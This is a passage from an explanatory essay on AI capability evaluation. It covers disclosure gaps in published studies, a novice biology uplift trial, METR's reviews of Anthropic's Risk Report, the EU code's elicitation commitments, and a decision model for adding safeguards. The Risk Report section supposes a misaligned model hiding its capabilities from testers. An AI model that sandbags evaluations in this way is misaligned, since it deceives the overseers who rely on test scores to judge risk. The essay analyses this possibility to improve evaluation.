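Suppose longer runs and fine-tuning then fail to raise the success rate. The testers could now give the third verdict, but about reliability: "We think there is a 10% chance that anyone spending up to $10,000 in the next six months will get this model to make the repair in more than half of its attempts." Readers may disagree with the 10%, but they know what it refers to and when to check it.

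### What published studies leave out

A reader needs to know the model version, the task, the scoring rule, the methods and the budget, because these define the capability that the score bounds. The reader also needs the number of attempts, to work out the statistical uncertainty, and the scores at several budgets, to see whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. The report should also give the date, because companies sometimes change the model behind a product's name. AISI asks its researchers to report elicitation methods that failed as well as those that worked, which helps others judge how thorough the search was.

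Testers need to describe the task carefully because AI abilities vary so much between fields. A METR researcher notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. "A time horizon of four hours" therefore means little unless the testers name the kind of work.

METR (2026) stated the limits of its evidence when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own, and it disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Readers can see that 10 business days would be too short for a failure in METR's own tests to be strong evidence that the model lacks a capability.

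Academic papers usually disclose much less. For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers published since 2022 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They obtained the full text of 4,766 and had a language model check which details each one gave.

| Detail, where it applied | Share of full-text papers giving it |
| --- | --- |
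| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

Only 36 of the 3,052 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score reported every relevant setting. The share rose from 0.6% of papers published in 2023 to 3% in 2026. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. In their hypothetical example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could not tell how narrow the test was.

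Many papers also test models that are well behind the best available. On a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess most of the test dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers reporting failures tend to test the weakest models, and found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions. Their figures don't show that any particular paper is wrong, and the papers with available full text weren't a random sample. Full disclosure doesn't guarantee good elicitation either, because a paper can describe a poor prompt in complete detail.

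Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. Its three core items are the exact model version, the scope of the capability claim (which has to fit the tier of model tested), and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences, which is little extra text for telling readers what was tested. A claim that a model can't do something would also need to include the budget and the number of attempts.

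### A null result from 153 novices

Answering questions about biology is different from helping people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models did not have the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

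The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This is a null result because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. But the interval runs from about a quarter of the completion rate without language models to 2.6 times that rate. If the true rate without them is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial was too small to narrow this range when so few people finished. If the models doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than 40% of the time, by a rough calculation.

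Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and the analysis deserves less weight because they designed it after the planned one.

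Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. It would be safer to say that the trial didn't detect an increase, since a rate 2.6 times as high would be substantial.

The trial also measured what novices got out of the models, which can be much less than the models could do. Participants struggled to get accurate answers on molecular cloning, for example, and more skilled prompters might have done better. So the result is closer to K, the best that attackers will manage, than to C, the capability under stated conditions. But it is an imperfect estimate of K, because it averages over a group, while the danger may come from an unusually able person, and because it covers models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

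### Acting when nobody can prove absence

A developer that can't prove a model is safe can leave a safety margin, such as the largest amount by which an earlier model's score later rose. If that margin is 30 percentage points and a score of 50% would count as dangerous, the developer should treat a model that scores 35% as dangerous, but could wait if it scores 15%.

The developer also has to test again as methods improve. In September 2026, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound risk with confidence even over a period of months. If so, a verdict of "unlikely" should expire within months. The developer should retest sooner if a new scaffold raises the scores of similar models.

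The third option is to add safeguards before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections against theft of the weights and use of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold that required these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for its earlier models. In the terms used here, the verdict had dropped from "unlikely to be able" to "not shown able", and Anthropic treated that as enough reason to act. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, so it was not assuming that the model had every capability it hadn't been proved to lack.

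By late 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for helping people make known biological or chemical weapons and for helping them develop novel ones. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. That judgement also means "unlikely", so it depends on how well Anthropic searched. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with it but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

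*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that lists biological safeguards among the steps that cost the company most commercially. To justify them, Amodei cites worrying results in trials of how much models help people, and apparent attempts at misuse that Anthropic blocked. The same exchange covers a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without that commitment, outsiders have to rely more on the company's judgement when its tests are inconclusive.

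### How a low risk can depend on an upper limit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had in July 2026, including some it had not released, and argues that they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

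Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A simple inequality shows how much then depends on capability. For a model to cause a catastrophe in this way, it has to be able to, it has to try, and the safeguards have to fail. So

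P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries) ≤ P(able)

If good evidence put the second and third factors at 10% each, the risk would be at most 1% even if the model were certainly able. Without such evidence, a cautious reviewer has to set both to 1, and the risk can be as high as P(able). Showing that P(able) is low requires an upper limit on capability, which test scores don't provide.

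The capability argument also depends partly on alignment. One of Anthropic's main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. A misaligned model would have a reason to hide what it can do. Someone who can't rule out misalignment therefore can't fully trust low scores, even though those scores are the reason the misalignment looks harmless. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right, because a model would have to hide its abilities in training and everyday work as well as in tests, which is much harder than failing a few evaluations. But confidence in the conclusion should not exceed the strength of the evidence against that kind of hiding.

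METR's reviewers had much more private data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research and development. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only the shared verdict of "low risk" would miss this disagreement about capability. Reports should therefore give separate verdicts on what a model can do and how dangerous it is.

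### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. The code's examples of elicitation methods include more computation at test time, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

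Signatories also agree to match the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically achieve. This makes K ≤ R, the assumption that testers do at least as well as attackers, a target that a company has to aim for. The company still has to estimate what attackers can do, and its estimate may be wrong. The code partly allows for such errors by requiring a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment.

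### When a test can change the decision

How much to spend on elicitation depends on whether the result could change what the developer does. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, H the expected harm if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, and s the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards prevent a fraction f of the harm, they are worth adding when

p > s / (fH)

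If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, the developer should add them if p is above 2%.

Say that p is 10% before testing. If the testers' methods would reveal the ability 90% of the time when it is there, and they find nothing, then p falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

and the developer can reasonably leave the safeguards out. If weaker methods would reveal the ability only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the developer should add them. A developer who used the weak methods but believed they were strong would release the model unprotected, at about four times the acceptable probability. This is how under-elicitation hides risk, and it is the best argument for spending heavily on the search.

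For worse harms, the search may not change the decision. If H were 10,000 times the cost of the safeguards, the cut-off would be 0.02%, and p would stay above it after either result. The developer should then add the safeguards and spend the testing budget on checking whether they work.

A developer could apply that rule to everything and treat every ability as present until someone proves it absent. This would protect against under-elicitation, but biologists with harmless questions would run into filters meant for terrorists, and small companies might not be able to afford the safeguards. Testing would also lose its purpose, because no realistic number of failed attempts could change the decision. Since nobody can prove most abilities absent, the rule would require the same protections for a weak language model from 2019 as for the most capable one today.
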